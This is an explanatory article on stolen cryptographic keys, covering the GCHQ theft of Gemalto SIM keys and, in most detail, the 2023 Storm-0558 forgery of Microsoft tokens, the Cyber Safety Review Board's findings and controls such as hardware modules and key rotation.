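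PBS's *NSA helped British steal cell phone codes, latest Snowden leak reveals* compares the operation's methods to those the United States often accuses Chinese government hackers of using against Western companies. The Intercept cites an earlier report that Australia's signals intelligence agency had also stolen about 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian phone company.

Gemalto learned the purpose of the 2010 attacks from a journalist almost five years later, whereas RSA caught its intruders during the theft. In the meantime, phone companies had no particular reason to replace their customers' cards. The leaked documents didn't help them much, because the published figures were totals for each operator and did not identify individual SIMs. Deutsche Telekom responded by changing the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards.

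### What has changed in phone standards

A phone company normally replaces a stolen SIM key by sending the customer a new card. In June 2017, 3GPP, the organisation that writes mobile phone standards, opened its *Study on Long Term Key Update Procedures (LTKUP)* (2017) to look for ways to replace keys remotely. A follow-up draft from 3GPP (2019) lists the problems to solve, including undetected leaks and the exposure of a whole batch of keys.

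It proposes two solutions. The manufacturer can put several sets of secrets on each card, so the phone company can switch to another set if a thief steals the first. This presumably helps only if the thief hasn't also intercepted the spare sets. Alternatively, the card and the network can agree on a new key remotely, so nobody has to deliver it. A later version, ETSI's *Study on detailed Long Term Key Update Process (LTKUP) detailed solutions* (2024), is still a technical report, which doesn't oblige phone companies to adopt either solution.

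*EAP-AKA' FS* (2022), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, cites the reported attacks on SIM manufacturers and says that the production and delivery of keys have since improved. It nevertheless proposes forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals a long-term key from decrypting previously recorded traffic. *Forward Secrecy Extension to the Improved Extensible Authentication Protocol Method*, by Arkko, Norrman and Preuß Mattsson, turned the proposal into a published standard for one of the methods phones use to log in to a network.

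The phone and the network each choose a temporary secret number and send the other a number calculated from it. For example, both might start with 5 and keep remainders after dividing by 23. If the phone chooses 3, it sends 5³ mod 23, which is 10. If the network chooses 7, it sends 5⁷ mod 23, which is 17. The phone then calculates 17³ mod 23 and the network calculates 10⁷ mod 23. Both get 14, which they use to make the encryption key, and they then delete the 3 and the 7. An eavesdropper has recorded only the 10 and the 17, and with numbers of realistic size can't calculate the 14 from them, even after stealing the Ki later.

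This protection is optional, so it works only where both the phone and the network support it. An attacker who has the Ki could still impersonate each to the other, but only during the connection and by transmitting signals that others might detect.

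## How a stolen Microsoft key opened government mailboxes in 2023

In May and June 2023, the group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The key could sign access tokens, so the group could forge tokens and send them to the mail service from any computer on the internet. The SIM keys that GCHQ collected were more limited, because they could decrypt a call only if somebody had recorded it within radio range of the phone.

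### How a service checks an access token

Microsoft runs two login systems, one for consumer accounts, such as Outlook.com mailboxes, and one for company and government accounts. The second was then called Azure Active Directory and is now called Entra. Each system has its own signing keys. Microsoft (2023) wrote in its first public notice of the intrusion that a key should be valid only for the system it belongs to.

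When a State Department employee signs in to her webmail, she gets a token, which is a short text signed with one of the business system's keys. It names her, her organisation, the service she wants to use and the login system that issued it. It also contains an expiry time and the signing key's identification number.

The mail service doesn't have the signing key, but Microsoft publishes the matching public keys in lists on the web. The service looks up the identification number in a list and checks the signature with the public key it finds there. It should then check that the token has not expired, that the token is meant for this service, and that the key belongs to the login system responsible for the user's account. In 2023, Microsoft's business email service, Exchange Online, left out the last check.

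The mail service does not check a token against the login system's records. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security firm Wiz, explains that a forger can therefore write a token himself, fill in the victim's email address and sign it on his own computer. The login system has no record of such a token because it never issued one.

### An old key and a shared list

Wiz identified the stolen key by comparing archived copies of Microsoft's published lists of keys with a fingerprint that Microsoft had released. The key's certificate ran from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021. Microsoft no longer used the key to sign tokens in 2023, but it had never removed the public half from its lists, for reasons that go back to a cloud outage in 2021. Services still accepted anything the key signed even though its certificate had expired, evidently because they relied on the lists and not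 on the expiry date.

This mistake alone was enough to expose consumer mailboxes. Business mailboxes became vulnerable because Microsoft tried to make software developers' work easier. Some applications accept both work and personal accounts, and customers wanted one place to find the keys for both. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing a single list of the keys for both login systems.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) reports that the company had documented how developers should check which keys were valid for which accounts. Microsoft also supplied a library of ready-made code for checking tokens, but it only checked the signature. When the mail system began using the common list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did all the necessary checks, so they didn't add a check that the key was valid for the account.

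For example, suppose a forged token lists the business login system as its issuer and the US ambassador in Beijing as its user, but is signed with the 2016 key. The mail service finds the key on the common list, and the signature matches. The list also records that the key belongs to the consumer system, so a service that checked this record against the token's issuer would reject the token. Exchange Online didn't check, so it opened the mailbox.

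The 2016 key could not open business mail in this way until 2022, when Microsoft changed a different product. Microsoft's leading theory is that the group got the key through an engineer's account that it broke into in 2021. If so, the group initially had a key to consumer accounts, and Microsoft's change made it far more valuable a year later. Microsoft does not know when the group noticed that the key also worked on business mail. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group had been experimenting with Microsoft's technology in test accounts and could have discovered this by trial and error.

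### From a forged token to a mailbox

The group presented its forged tokens to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Exchange Online. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), Outlook Web Access then issued a genuine token for fetching mail. Another design flaw let the group trade this token for a new one and so renew its access without forging a token each time.

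The group wrote scripts that used these tokens to download messages, attachments and whole conversations. The scripts could send their requests through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, or through other relay computers. Some relays were near the victims, probably so that the logins would look ordinary. From 15 May, the group also ran dedicated servers with their own login page for handling the tokens.

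Microsoft told the Review Board that Storm-0558 had previously used more sophisticated covert networks, but that a disruption had forced it onto servers that investigators could identify more easily once they knew about the intrusion.

### The victims

Microsoft first reported that the group had breached about 25 organisations, but the Review Board later counted 22. They included government agencies and three think tanks. Outside the United States, the group breached four government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions. It also opened 503 personal accounts of people connected with the victims, at least 391 of them in the United States. The 2016 key was made for personal accounts, so the group could have opened those 503 even if Exchange Online had checked its tokens properly.

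The best-known victims were Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Don Bacon, a Republican congressman who belonged to the House Armed Services Committee and the Taiwan Caucus. The group also read the mail of Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia. US officials quoted by Fortune (2023) called the espionage "surgical" and said none of the systems involved was classified.

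The group stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department. Reuters' *Chinese hackers steal US State Dept emails in Microsoft breach* (2023), citing a Senate staffer who had attended a briefing, reported that they came from ten accounts. Nine belonged to people working on East Asia and the Pacific and one to someone working on Europe. The Review Board counts 13 State Department accounts, perhaps because the group opened three without taking anything. The average of about 6,000 emails for each of the ten accounts suggests that the group copied nearly entire mailboxes instead of looking for particular messages.

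The same staffer said the hackers had obtained a list of every State Department email address, according to ABC17 News' *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from senior State Department officials in May*. Such a list would still be useful for phishing after the key stopped working.

The timing suggests that the group wanted information about senior American officials' visits to China. Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing in mid-June, and some of the first compromised accounts the State Department found belonged to staff preparing his trip. Microsoft told Bacon that it also saw a connection with Raimondo's visit to China in late August. By then the group had been shut out for almost two months, so it could only have read about the early planning.

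The intrusion may have begun before 15 May, the date Microsoft gave. The Review Board heard that Microsoft had based this date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days. The group set up its token server that day, which supports Microsoft's date, but it had been using some of its relay computers since March.

### The State Department's alarm

Security staff at the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day, a rule they had named "Big Yellow Taxi" produced several alerts. The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records each time someone opens a mailbox item and the application they used. The department had listed the applications that normally opened its mail and what they normally did, so the rule could flag anything different. The department had been working on detecting unusual mailbox access for three years.

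In June the log showed department mailboxes being opened by an application that did not usually open them. The staff rated the activity as only a moderate concern, but they reported it to Microsoft that Friday and investigated over the holiday weekend. By Monday they knew someone had got into six accounts.

CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion, according to CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023). CISA's re-enactment later indicated that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. But Microsoft supplied it only to customers who bought a premium licence. The State Department had one, called G5, but few if any of the other victims did.

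Buying the licence would not have been enough, because the log is very large and the Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. A small think tank could hardly have built an alert like Big Yellow Taxi. Even so, the State Department's purchase protected customers who had not bought the log, since the department's report led Microsoft to all the other victims.

### Why other victims could not look back

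Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the department was also a victim. Microsoft first said the group had taken data on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft turned on the premium log for the department, which could then see activity from that point on but not what the group had read before, because Microsoft had not collected those entries for customers without the licence. Microsoft shared parts of its other internal records, but these were too incomplete for the department to make a full assessment.

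British victims did not have the premium log either, so the National Cyber Security Centre could not confirm what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft initially thought that the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices, and the centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, which had nothing to do with the intrusion.

Individuals were also hard to reach. Microsoft sent them emails, text messages and other alerts, but some people took these for spam, and the FBI ended up contacting every account owner it could identify. Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password looked suspicious, so he changed the password without using the link, but a new password could not have kept the group out. He only learned about the intrusion from the FBI a month later.

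### How Microsoft recognised the forgeries

Microsoft's analysts found that the tokens used to read the State Department's mail did not match any issued by the business login system. They suspected that someone had stolen a business signing key. On 26 June they found that the tokens had been signed with a consumer key, and by the end of the next day they were confident that the key was stolen.

Unusually, Microsoft could tell the thief's signatures from its own. It no longer signed anything with the 2016 key, so any recent signature made with it had to be the thief's, and none of its systems used a consumer key to sign tokens for business accounts. Once the analysts knew which key to look for, they could search Microsoft's logs for every use of it and list the victims. If the group had stolen a current business key and used it only for business accounts, its tokens would have been much harder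 to pick out from millions of genuine ones, and Microsoft would have had to check tokens against its records of those it had issued.

### When the key stopped working

In its chronology, the Review Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but the same report says Microsoft discovered the key's misuse on 26 June. Both dates can't be right if Microsoft invalidated the key because it had been stolen.

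Microsoft gives later dates. It says that on 26 June Outlook Web Access stopped renewing tokens in the way the group had exploited, and on 27 June it began rejecting tokens signed with the 2016 key. Microsoft had replaced the key by 29 June, and on 3 July it blocked the old key for the affected consumer accounts so that tokens made earlier would no longer work.

Microsoft's dates are more convincing than the Review Board's date of 24 June. Wiz found the key in a copy of the public list from 27 June but not in one saved on about 5 July. The group also set up four new token servers on 28 and 29 June, which would make sense if its old method had just failed, and had abandoned them all by 4 July. The Review Board cites Microsoft's analysis and an unnamed source for the 24 June date, but the analysis does not mention it. The date may be a mistake or refer to an earlier countermeasure. If Microsoft's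 dates are right, the group could have kept using the key against business mailboxes for 11 days after the State Department's first report.

### What else the key could open

Microsoft said it had seen the group use forged tokens only for Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com. On 21 July, Wiz estimated that the key could do much more, because many other applications trusted the same lists of public keys. These included Microsoft's SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, and other companies' websites with a "Login with Microsoft" button.

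An application's exposure depended on whose accounts it accepted. If it accepted personal accounts, the thief could log in as any of those users. If it also accepted work accounts, the thief could impersonate those users too if the developers had left out the same check that Exchange Online lacked. Applications that accepted accounts from only one organisation were safe, as were those that used an older version of Microsoft's login method. Wiz thought millions of applications were potentially vulnerable.

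Microsoft replied that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild", as CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach* reported. This is consistent with Wiz's analysis, which described what the key could do, not what the group had done with it. Microsoft had helped Wiz check the analysis for technical accuracy. The Review Board later agreed that the group could have used the key on other applications.

Microsoft's assurance is stronger for its own services, where it could search its logs for the key, than for applications that other companies run. A forger does not contact Microsoft's login system, so the only evidence would be in the application's own logs, and Wiz pointed out that these rarely record a token or the key that signed it. An intruder could also have used a forged login to create a separate password or key inside an application, which would still work after Microsoft cancelled the 2016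 key. Nobody has reported such a case, but most of the companies concerned had no good way to look for one.

The group's choice of targets is the best reason to doubt that it used the key more widely. It mostly read the mail of people who dealt with subjects of interest to China. Microsoft attributed this to caution, and the Review Board thinks the group also prioritized valuable information that would soon go out of date, such as plans for Blinken's trip.

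However, the group had already reached 22 organisations when Microsoft stopped it, and it might have gone on to others. It was still opening State Department mailboxes several days after the department raised the alarm. Its selectiveness also doesn't show that it was cautious about everything, since it took 60,000 emails from one government department in a few weeks.

### Who Storm-0558 is

Microsoft uses names beginning with "Storm" for groups it is still trying to understand. In August 2024 it renamed this group Antique Typhoon, using the label "Typhoon" for groups from China. The group had previously targeted American and European government bodies, and people connected with Taiwan or the Uyghurs. It usually got into email accounts by phishing or by stealing passwords from infected computers. Microsoft had seen its interest in stealing tokens since at least August 2021, but had not seen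 it forge them with a stolen key before.

Some of the evidence for a Chinese origin is circumstantial. Between April and July 2023, the group worked mainly from Monday to Friday, between 8 am and 5 pm Chinese time. These hours also fit several other places in Asia, as with the intruders at RSA, but the choice of victims makes China much more likely. In its July 2023 analysis, Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that the group was based in China, although its public notice three days earlier had simply called the group China-based.

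American officials differed in how firmly they linked the group to China. The Review Board's chair and deputy chair wrote that it was associated with the Chinese government. According to Silicon UK's *Chinese Hackers Stole 60,000 US State Department Emails*, the State Department's spokesman said in September 2023 that the department had not made its own attribution but had no reason to doubt Microsoft's.

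The group's history is more disputed. The Review Board reports that the group has been active since about 2000. Its main evidence connecting the group to Operation Aurora and the RSA theft is a link that Google's analysts found through at least one entity. The Board uses stronger wording elsewhere in its report. It writes in the summary that "industry" links Storm-0558 to both attacks, and in the findings it treats them as earlier attempts by the same attackers. *Operation Aurora*, a short entry in Wiz's incident database, simply lists Storm-0558 as the attacker.

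The groups have similar interests. The Aurora attackers looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who worked on it, and the places where companies kept the keys for login cookies, small files that keep a user signed in. They also forged tokens to read people's email. Such knowledge is almost exactly what someone would need to carry out the 2023 intrusion. But it would be useful to any intelligence service, so a shared interest in login systems is only modest evidence that the same people were responsible.

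Microsoft has high confidence that Storm-0558 is a distinct group, despite slight overlaps with another Chinese group called Violet Typhoon or APT31. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google, because Microsoft was separating Storm-0558 from other groups it tracks today, and a group distinct from those could still have carried out Aurora 14 years earlier. But Microsoft's July 2023 analysis doesn't mention Aurora or RSA, and Microsoft's table of hacker groups lists no other security company's name for Antique Typhoon.

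Security companies had not agreed on who was behind Aurora either, which further complicates Google's link. In 2012 Symantec attributed Aurora to attackers it called the Elderwood gang. According to SecurityWeek's *RSA*, Google had said that the Aurora attackers had the Chinese government's backing, but RSA thought there was too little proof that China was behind Elderwood. A year later, Symantec said that Hidden Lynx, the hackers for hire it blamed for the Bit9 theft, might have been involved in Aurora. Insurance Journal (2013) noted that Symantec did not allege that the Chinese government took part.

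These claims do not establish that one group stole from Google, RSA, Bit9 and Microsoft, because each link is uncertain and the companies define their groups differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) warns that exact comparisons between companies' groups are rarely possible, because no two companies see the same evidence. Google may therefore have good private evidence for the link it draws to Aurora and RSA.

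### Keys taken from customers' own servers

Intruders have also forged credentials with keys that belonged to individual customers. In 2020, hackers whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers explored the networks of a small fraction of them.

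Some of these organisations checked employees' passwords on their own server and had configured Microsoft's cloud to trust tokens signed by it. The hackers stole the server's signing key, forged tokens for the employees they were targeting and read their email in the cloud. The forgery worked in much the same way as in 2023, but each key gave access to only one organisation's accounts, so the hackers needed a separate break-in for every victim. They also did not need a flaw in Microsoft's checks, because the customer had configured the cloud to trust the stolen key.

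In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to copy secrets called machine keys from servers that customers ran themselves. A SharePoint server uses these keys to sign data that it sends to a user's browser, so that it can check that the data comes back unchanged. Someone who has the keys can sign their own data, and the server will accept it and run the commands hidden inside. Microsoft blamed three groups that it believed were based in China, including Violet Typhoon.

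Microsoft released an emergency update that closed the flaws but did not change the keys, so an attacker who had already copied them could get back into a fully updated server. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace their machine keys and restart the web server software as well. In 2023 Microsoft had replaced the stolen key on its own systems without customers having to act, but in 2025 the owner of every affected server had to replace the keys.

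## What the Cyber Safety Review Board found about the loss of the key

Microsoft cut Storm-0558 off from business mailboxes within two weeks of the State Department's report, but it has never been able to explain how the group got the 2016 key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report gives the fullest account of Microsoft's search for an explanation. The US government published it on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

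### The Board and its powers

The Board was created under an executive order that President Biden issued in May 2021, and the Microsoft case was its third review, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*. Twelve members took part, eight from government bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, and four from outside government. They heard from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, the State and Commerce departments, Congressman Bacon's office, Wiz, and Microsoft's cloud competitors Amazon, Google and Oracle.

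Congress had never written the Board into law, so it could not force anyone to answer and had to rely on what companies chose to provide, as Representative Andrew Garbarino pointed out at a hearing in June 2024 (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *A Cascade of Security Failures*, 2025). By the Board's account, Microsoft cooperated fully. But most of what the Board reports about events inside Microsoft comes from the company's own briefings and written answers, many other statements rest on sources the Board kept anonymous, and outsiders can't check either kind.

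### The 46 hypotheses

After Microsoft learned that the key had been stolen, it drew up 46 hypotheses about how it happened, ranging from thieves using a quantum computer to an insider copying the key when Microsoft created it. It assigned a team to each hypothesis. Each team had to try to prove that the theft had happened that way, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. A team's work could therefore be useful even if it never learned whether the thieves had used that method.

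Microsoft found no sign of a break-in at the signing system and no evidence of a malicious insider. It obtained the malware that the group used to sign its tokens, which helped it trace what the group had done with the key but not where the key had come from. It was also scanning its network for stray copies of the key, and told the Cyber Safety Review Board nine months after discovering the intrusion that the work was still going on.

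The search was hard partly because a thief could have copied the key at any time between its creation in 2016 and the first known forgeries in May 2023. Microsoft did not have the logs to narrow this period.

### The engineer's laptop

Microsoft's main lead was an earlier intrusion by the same group, Storm-0558. In April 2020, Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks, a company that worked on 5G mobile technology. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had infected an Affirmed engineer's laptop before the purchase because the group was interested in his field. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate account, which he used on the infected laptop. The group copied one of his access tokens and used it to enter Microsoft's network as him.

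The group was in the network at some point between April and August 2021. It searched internal documents for information on how Microsoft ran its cloud and login systems, and Microsoft believes the group obtained sensitive login data. This material would be useful to someone planning to forge tokens.

But Microsoft has no direct evidence that Storm-0558 took the key at that time. It told the Board that the two intrusions were probably connected because it knew of no other time the group had been in its network. This argument is weak, because Microsoft had failed to notice the theft of the key and could have missed another intrusion too.

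### The crash dump

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an apparent explanation for the loss of the key, involving a crash dump. A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory that a computer can save when the program crashes, so that engineers can look for the fault. A program that signs tokens may have the signing key in memory while it runs, so its crash dump could contain the key.

According to Microsoft, its consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump. The software that made the dump should have removed any keys, but one remained because of a race condition, in which two processes try to use the same resource at once. Microsoft's systems failed to detect the key, and staff moved the dump from the isolated signing network to a debugging system on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 later broke into the account of an engineer who had access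 to that system. Microsoft no longer had logs that would show the group taking the file, but it called this the "most probable mechanism" by which the group got the key.

The theory was attractive because it explained how a key could leave an isolated network without anybody breaking into that network. The dates also fitted, because the crash happened in the earliest month the 2021 intrusion could have begun. The theory required only a series of small failures and an intruder who knew what to look for.

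The post read as though the investigation were finished. It said that the technical work "has concluded" and marked several faults as corrected. A week later, TechTarget's *Risk & Repeat* noted that many questions remained.

Microsoft realised soon afterwards that parts of the post were wrong. It had never found a crash dump with the key in it. In November 2023 it admitted this to the Board, but said it had not decided whether to correct the post. It also told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that explaining its deliberations would reveal legally privileged advice. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the Board's report.

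In the correction, Microsoft said it had not found such a dump. It also revised its account of the race condition, which could have affected whether a dump left the signing network but not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft had originally described moving the dump as consistent with standard practice, but now said only that its rules had not prohibited it. Lawfare judged that Microsoft's September theory had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

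Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the House committee that he had asked his staff the same question when he read the Board's report, and that they had said the change in the theory gave customers nothing to act on. He conceded that Microsoft had updated the post "at least one time too few".

The staff's argument is poor because a customer who believed the September post would have thought that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw, and could have decided to keep sensitive mail with Microsoft. After the correction, the same customer would know that the flaw might still exist. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys.

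### Has anyone found the answer since?

Microsoft's correction kept a broader version of the theory as its "leading hypothesis", which was that the key left the signing network through some operational error and the group then used the engineer's account to find it in a debugging system. The Board had seen no evidence for this either. In June 2024 Smith told the committee that the Chinese had acquired the key in 2021 and, he thought, kept it "in storage" until they were ready to use it. He offered no new evidence, and three months earlier the Board had written that Microsoft did not know when the theft took place.

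Microsoft has not updated its post since the correction of March 2024. Wiz's *microsoft signing key compromise*, an entry in its incident database, says only that the debugging server "may have" held the dump. BTW Media's *microsoft storm 0558 and the signing key failure*, a more recent commentary, also concludes that the public record doesn't show how the group got the key.

### Why a seven-year-old key still worked

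Microsoft designed its consumer login system more than 20 years ago, and staff replaced its signing keys by hand. Microsoft later automated key replacement in its newer system for businesses. It meant to bring the consumer system up to the same standard but had not done so by 2023.

Replacing a key by hand is risky because if staff withdraw the old key while a service still depends on it, that service starts to reject genuine users. After a major cloud outage in 2021 that it linked to manual rotation, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but postponed this because strengthening the consumer key systems proved unexpectedly difficult.

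A short pause might have done little harm, but Microsoft had not finished the automatic system that would have made rotation safe again. It also had no way to alert the responsible teams to the age of their active keys, so the key was still valid two years after its planned retirement.

### Was the intrusion preventable?

The Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred". In support, it listed things Microsoft could have done differently, though most of them would have affected what the thieves could do with the key, not whether they could steal it.

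Regular rotation might not have stopped the theft, because a group able to steal a key in 2021 could have taken whichever one was current. But Exchange Online did not start accepting consumer keys by mistake until 2022. If the group stole a key in the summer of 2021 and Microsoft retired it a few months later, that key would never have worked on business mailboxes, and the group would have had to steal another to read the State Department's mail in 2023.

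The Board names three ways Microsoft could have got rid of the old key. Finishing the automatic system for replacing keys would almost certainly have worked. Continuing to replace them by hand would probably have been enough, although Microsoft did this so rarely that it had planned to keep this key for five years. An alert about old keys is the least convincing. Microsoft had set a retirement date for the key and postponed it, so somebody already knew about it, and an alert would have helped only if someone had then acted on it.

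If Exchange Online had checked which type of account the key was for, the key would have worked only on personal accounts. This is the least speculative part of the Board's case, because Microsoft identified the missing check and added it.

The Board also thinks that Microsoft could have detected the forgeries itself. Some cloud companies put private details into their tokens, so that a token without them sets off an alarm. The Board admits that a careful forger might learn to copy these details. Microsoft could also have used a simpler alarm for any new token signed with the disused 2016 key. That alarm should have gone off at the first forgery, weeks before the State Department noticed anything, however well the group imitated Microsoft's tokens.

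Only a few of the Board's criticisms concern the theft itself. A proper inspection of the engineer's laptop might have kept the group out of the network in 2021, but this would have prevented the theft only if the group took the key then. Storing the key in a hardware security module would have made it harder to steal by almost any method, and would probably have kept it out of a crash dump. With better logs, Microsoft might have detected the theft or at least learned afterwards how it happened.

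The Board's conclusion is therefore well supported for the reading of government mail in 2023, which several ordinary measures would have prevented or exposed. It is much less well supported for the theft of the key, because nobody can show that a particular precaution would have stopped the theft without knowing how it happened.

### The finding on security culture

The Board also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable, but thought that together they showed Microsoft gave security too little weight.

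This argument is strongest where security competed with something Microsoft's customers would notice. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but not an old key that still works. Microsoft stopped rotating keys to avoid more outages and then left the old key in place for two years. It also put customers' convenience first with the combined list of keys, and it charged extra for the log that exposed the intrusion. Smith told the committee that the company had focused on the cost of keeping such logs and that he wished it had moved faster to provide them free.

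Microsoft knew about key rotation, because it had already automated it for business accounts. Operation Aurora had also shown by 2010 that spies were interested in login systems, and the Board found that other cloud companies had redesigned their systems in response. Any company that managed logins for governments had reason to learn from Aurora, whoever was behind it.

Microsoft's handling of information also counts against it. During the intrusion, it delayed contacting CISA because it did not yet know the cause and wanted to be more certain before sharing data. Yet in September it published a cause it could not support and left the error uncorrected for six months. In January 2024, it disclosed that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had got into the email of its senior staff. The hackers went on to reach some of its source code and internal systems. The Board had not investigated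 that intrusion but took it as a sign that the problems continued.

More direct evidence appeared on the morning of the June hearing, when the news site ProPublica published a former Microsoft employee's claim that he had warned the company about a weakness in its login software years before Russian hackers exploited it in the SolarWinds campaign. Another former employee said that people were promoted for releasing new products, not for fixing security bugs. Smith told the committee that he had not yet read the article, and that the weakness lay in a standard used across the industry. If the account of promotions is right, it supports the Board's finding better than most of what the Board published, because it describes how Microsoft rewarded its staff. The Board's report contains no security budgets, staffing figures or internal messages, so its conclusions about the culture are inferences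 from the results.

### Microsoft's response

Microsoft's first reaction was partly defensive. Axios' *Government board pins China hack on Microsoft's 'inadequate' cybersecurity strategies* (2024) quoted a spokesperson as saying that no organisation was immune to well-resourced attackers. The Record reported that the spokesperson's statement also included a complaint that state hackers operated "without meaningful deterrence".

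The company had changed its tone by June, when Smith (2024), in *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report. He apologised to those affected and told the committee that Microsoft would carry out all 16 recommendations that applied to it, out of the Board's 25. He said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on security improvements and that every employee's performance review would now cover security.

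Microsoft also tied one third of the "individual performance element" of its top executives' annual bonuses to security. Representative Seth Magaziner asked how large that element was, and Smith guessed 15 to 20% of an executive's cash pay. By that estimate, about 5 to 7% of cash pay would depend on security, and a much smaller share of total pay, because these executives also receive stock. Magaziner noted that a security failure might not be discovered until years after the company had paid the bonus, and suggested a way to take the money back.

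The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reported that Smith sometimes accepted responsibility but also deflected criticism. When members asked why the State Department had found the intrusion before Microsoft did, he replied, "That's the way it should work", explaining that nobody can see everything. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that the government paid Microsoft to find the culprits. Smith's point is reasonable in general, since a customer knows best who normally opens its mail, but only Microsoft could see that someone was signing tokens with a key the company had stopped using.

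Smith also rejected the Board's claim that Microsoft had drifted away from a 2002 instruction by Bill Gates to put security before new features. He thought the company had hired so many security specialists that everyone else began to leave security to them, which is still an admission that something had gone wrong with the culture.

### How fair was the Board?

TechTarget reported that security professionals had broadly praised the Board's work. Shostack + Friends Blog praised the Board for fairly recording that Microsoft's response to the intrusion had gone well in many ways. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), written by a member of the Board, also credited Microsoft with a significant effort to replace outdated systems. But there are reasonable objections to the report.

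The Board knew, with hindsight, which key and which missing check would matter, whereas Microsoft's managers in 2021 presumably had many unfinished projects and had just seen rotation cause a serious outage. This is a fair defence of the decision to pause rotation, and perhaps of the flaw in Exchange Online, which nobody at Microsoft had noticed. But it is a poor defence of failing to retire the key over the next two years, because Microsoft had set the retirement date itself and so knew the key was overdue.

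The attackers' skill can't explain why the key still worked in 2023 or why it gave access to business email. A company that expects to lose a key now and then has all the more reason to limit what a stolen one can do. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, dismissed the objection that a determined state will get in somewhere, saying that the intrusion was "not sophisticated" by any measure. He had no basis for saying so about the theft. Nobody knows how the group carried it out, and the FBI and CISA thought the attackers were highly sophisticated.

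Smith also objected that people from competing companies sat on the Board. Magaziner replied that those members had taken no part in the findings, the report or the recommendations. The list of participants supports him, since none of the twelve worked for another big cloud company. The closest to a competitor was a security executive from Verizon, the telephone company.

The competitors still had influence as witnesses. Google, Amazon and Oracle described their own security to the Board, which used their practices to show what Microsoft lacked. Smith did not believe Microsoft had ever seen what they told the Board. The Board also drew its list of good practices from several companies, and says only that each practice is followed by at least one major provider. Microsoft may therefore have fallen short of a standard that none of its rivals fully met, although this would not excuse its failure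 to retire the key.

Smith warned that the next company the Board invited might be less willing to share everything. Thompson had already told the hearing that any company that obstructed the Board would speed up proposals to strengthen the Board's powers.

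## Controls that limit the damage of a stolen key, and who has adopted them

To read the State Department's mail, Storm-0558 had to copy a signing key, find out what the key could open while services still accepted it, and present forged tokens that passed as genuine. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended designs that make each of these steps harder. None of them stops every attacker, and several have drawbacks that customers would notice.

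### Storing the key where nobody can copy it

A hardware security module (HSM) makes a key much harder to copy, but an intruder in the owner's network can still use the module to produce signatures, as DigiNotar's intruder did. The number of signatures is also a problem for cloud companies. Microsoft has more than a billion customers, and a login system that sends every token to a module can issue tokens no faster than the module can sign them. The Board accepted that ordinary modules may not be practical at some scales, but it still wanted companies to keep their keys in an isolated system and release them as little as possible.

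Microsoft sells HSM services and has described similar limits. Its *Enforcing trust and transparency* explains that programs reach central modules over a network, which can slow the programs down as the workload grows, and that trouble at a central service affects everyone who uses it. Microsoft's solution is a small module built into every new server in its Azure cloud. This suits a key that only one server needs, but a login key shared by thousands of servers would have to be copied into thousands of modules, and each transfer could give a thief a chance to steal it. The announcement presents the module as protection for customers' programs and does not mention Microsoft's own login keys.

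### Replacing the key before a thief can use it

Frequent rotation limits the damage if a thief copies a key. Suppose he steals it at a random moment in its life and needs three months to find a use for it. If the key is valid for seven years, or 84 months, he fails only if he steals it in the last three. His chance of success is therefore 81 in 84, or about 96%, and he gets 39 months of use on average. If the owner replaces the key every month, as the Board suggested, the stolen key stops working at least two months before he is ready.

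The example assumes the thief steals only once. If he is still inside the signing system, he can take next month's key too. He can also use what he learned in those three months after the first key expires. If he discovered a missing check like the one in Exchange Online, he could use a second stolen key immediately. A monthly key would then give him about two weeks of use on average, compared with three and a half years for the seven-year key.

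The main drawback of rotating keys is the risk of an outage, which a company can cause by introducing the new key too quickly or withdrawing the old one too soon. Services keep their own copies of the list of public keys and refresh them at different times. If the login system starts signing with a new key before a mail server has fetched the new list, that server will reject legitimate users.

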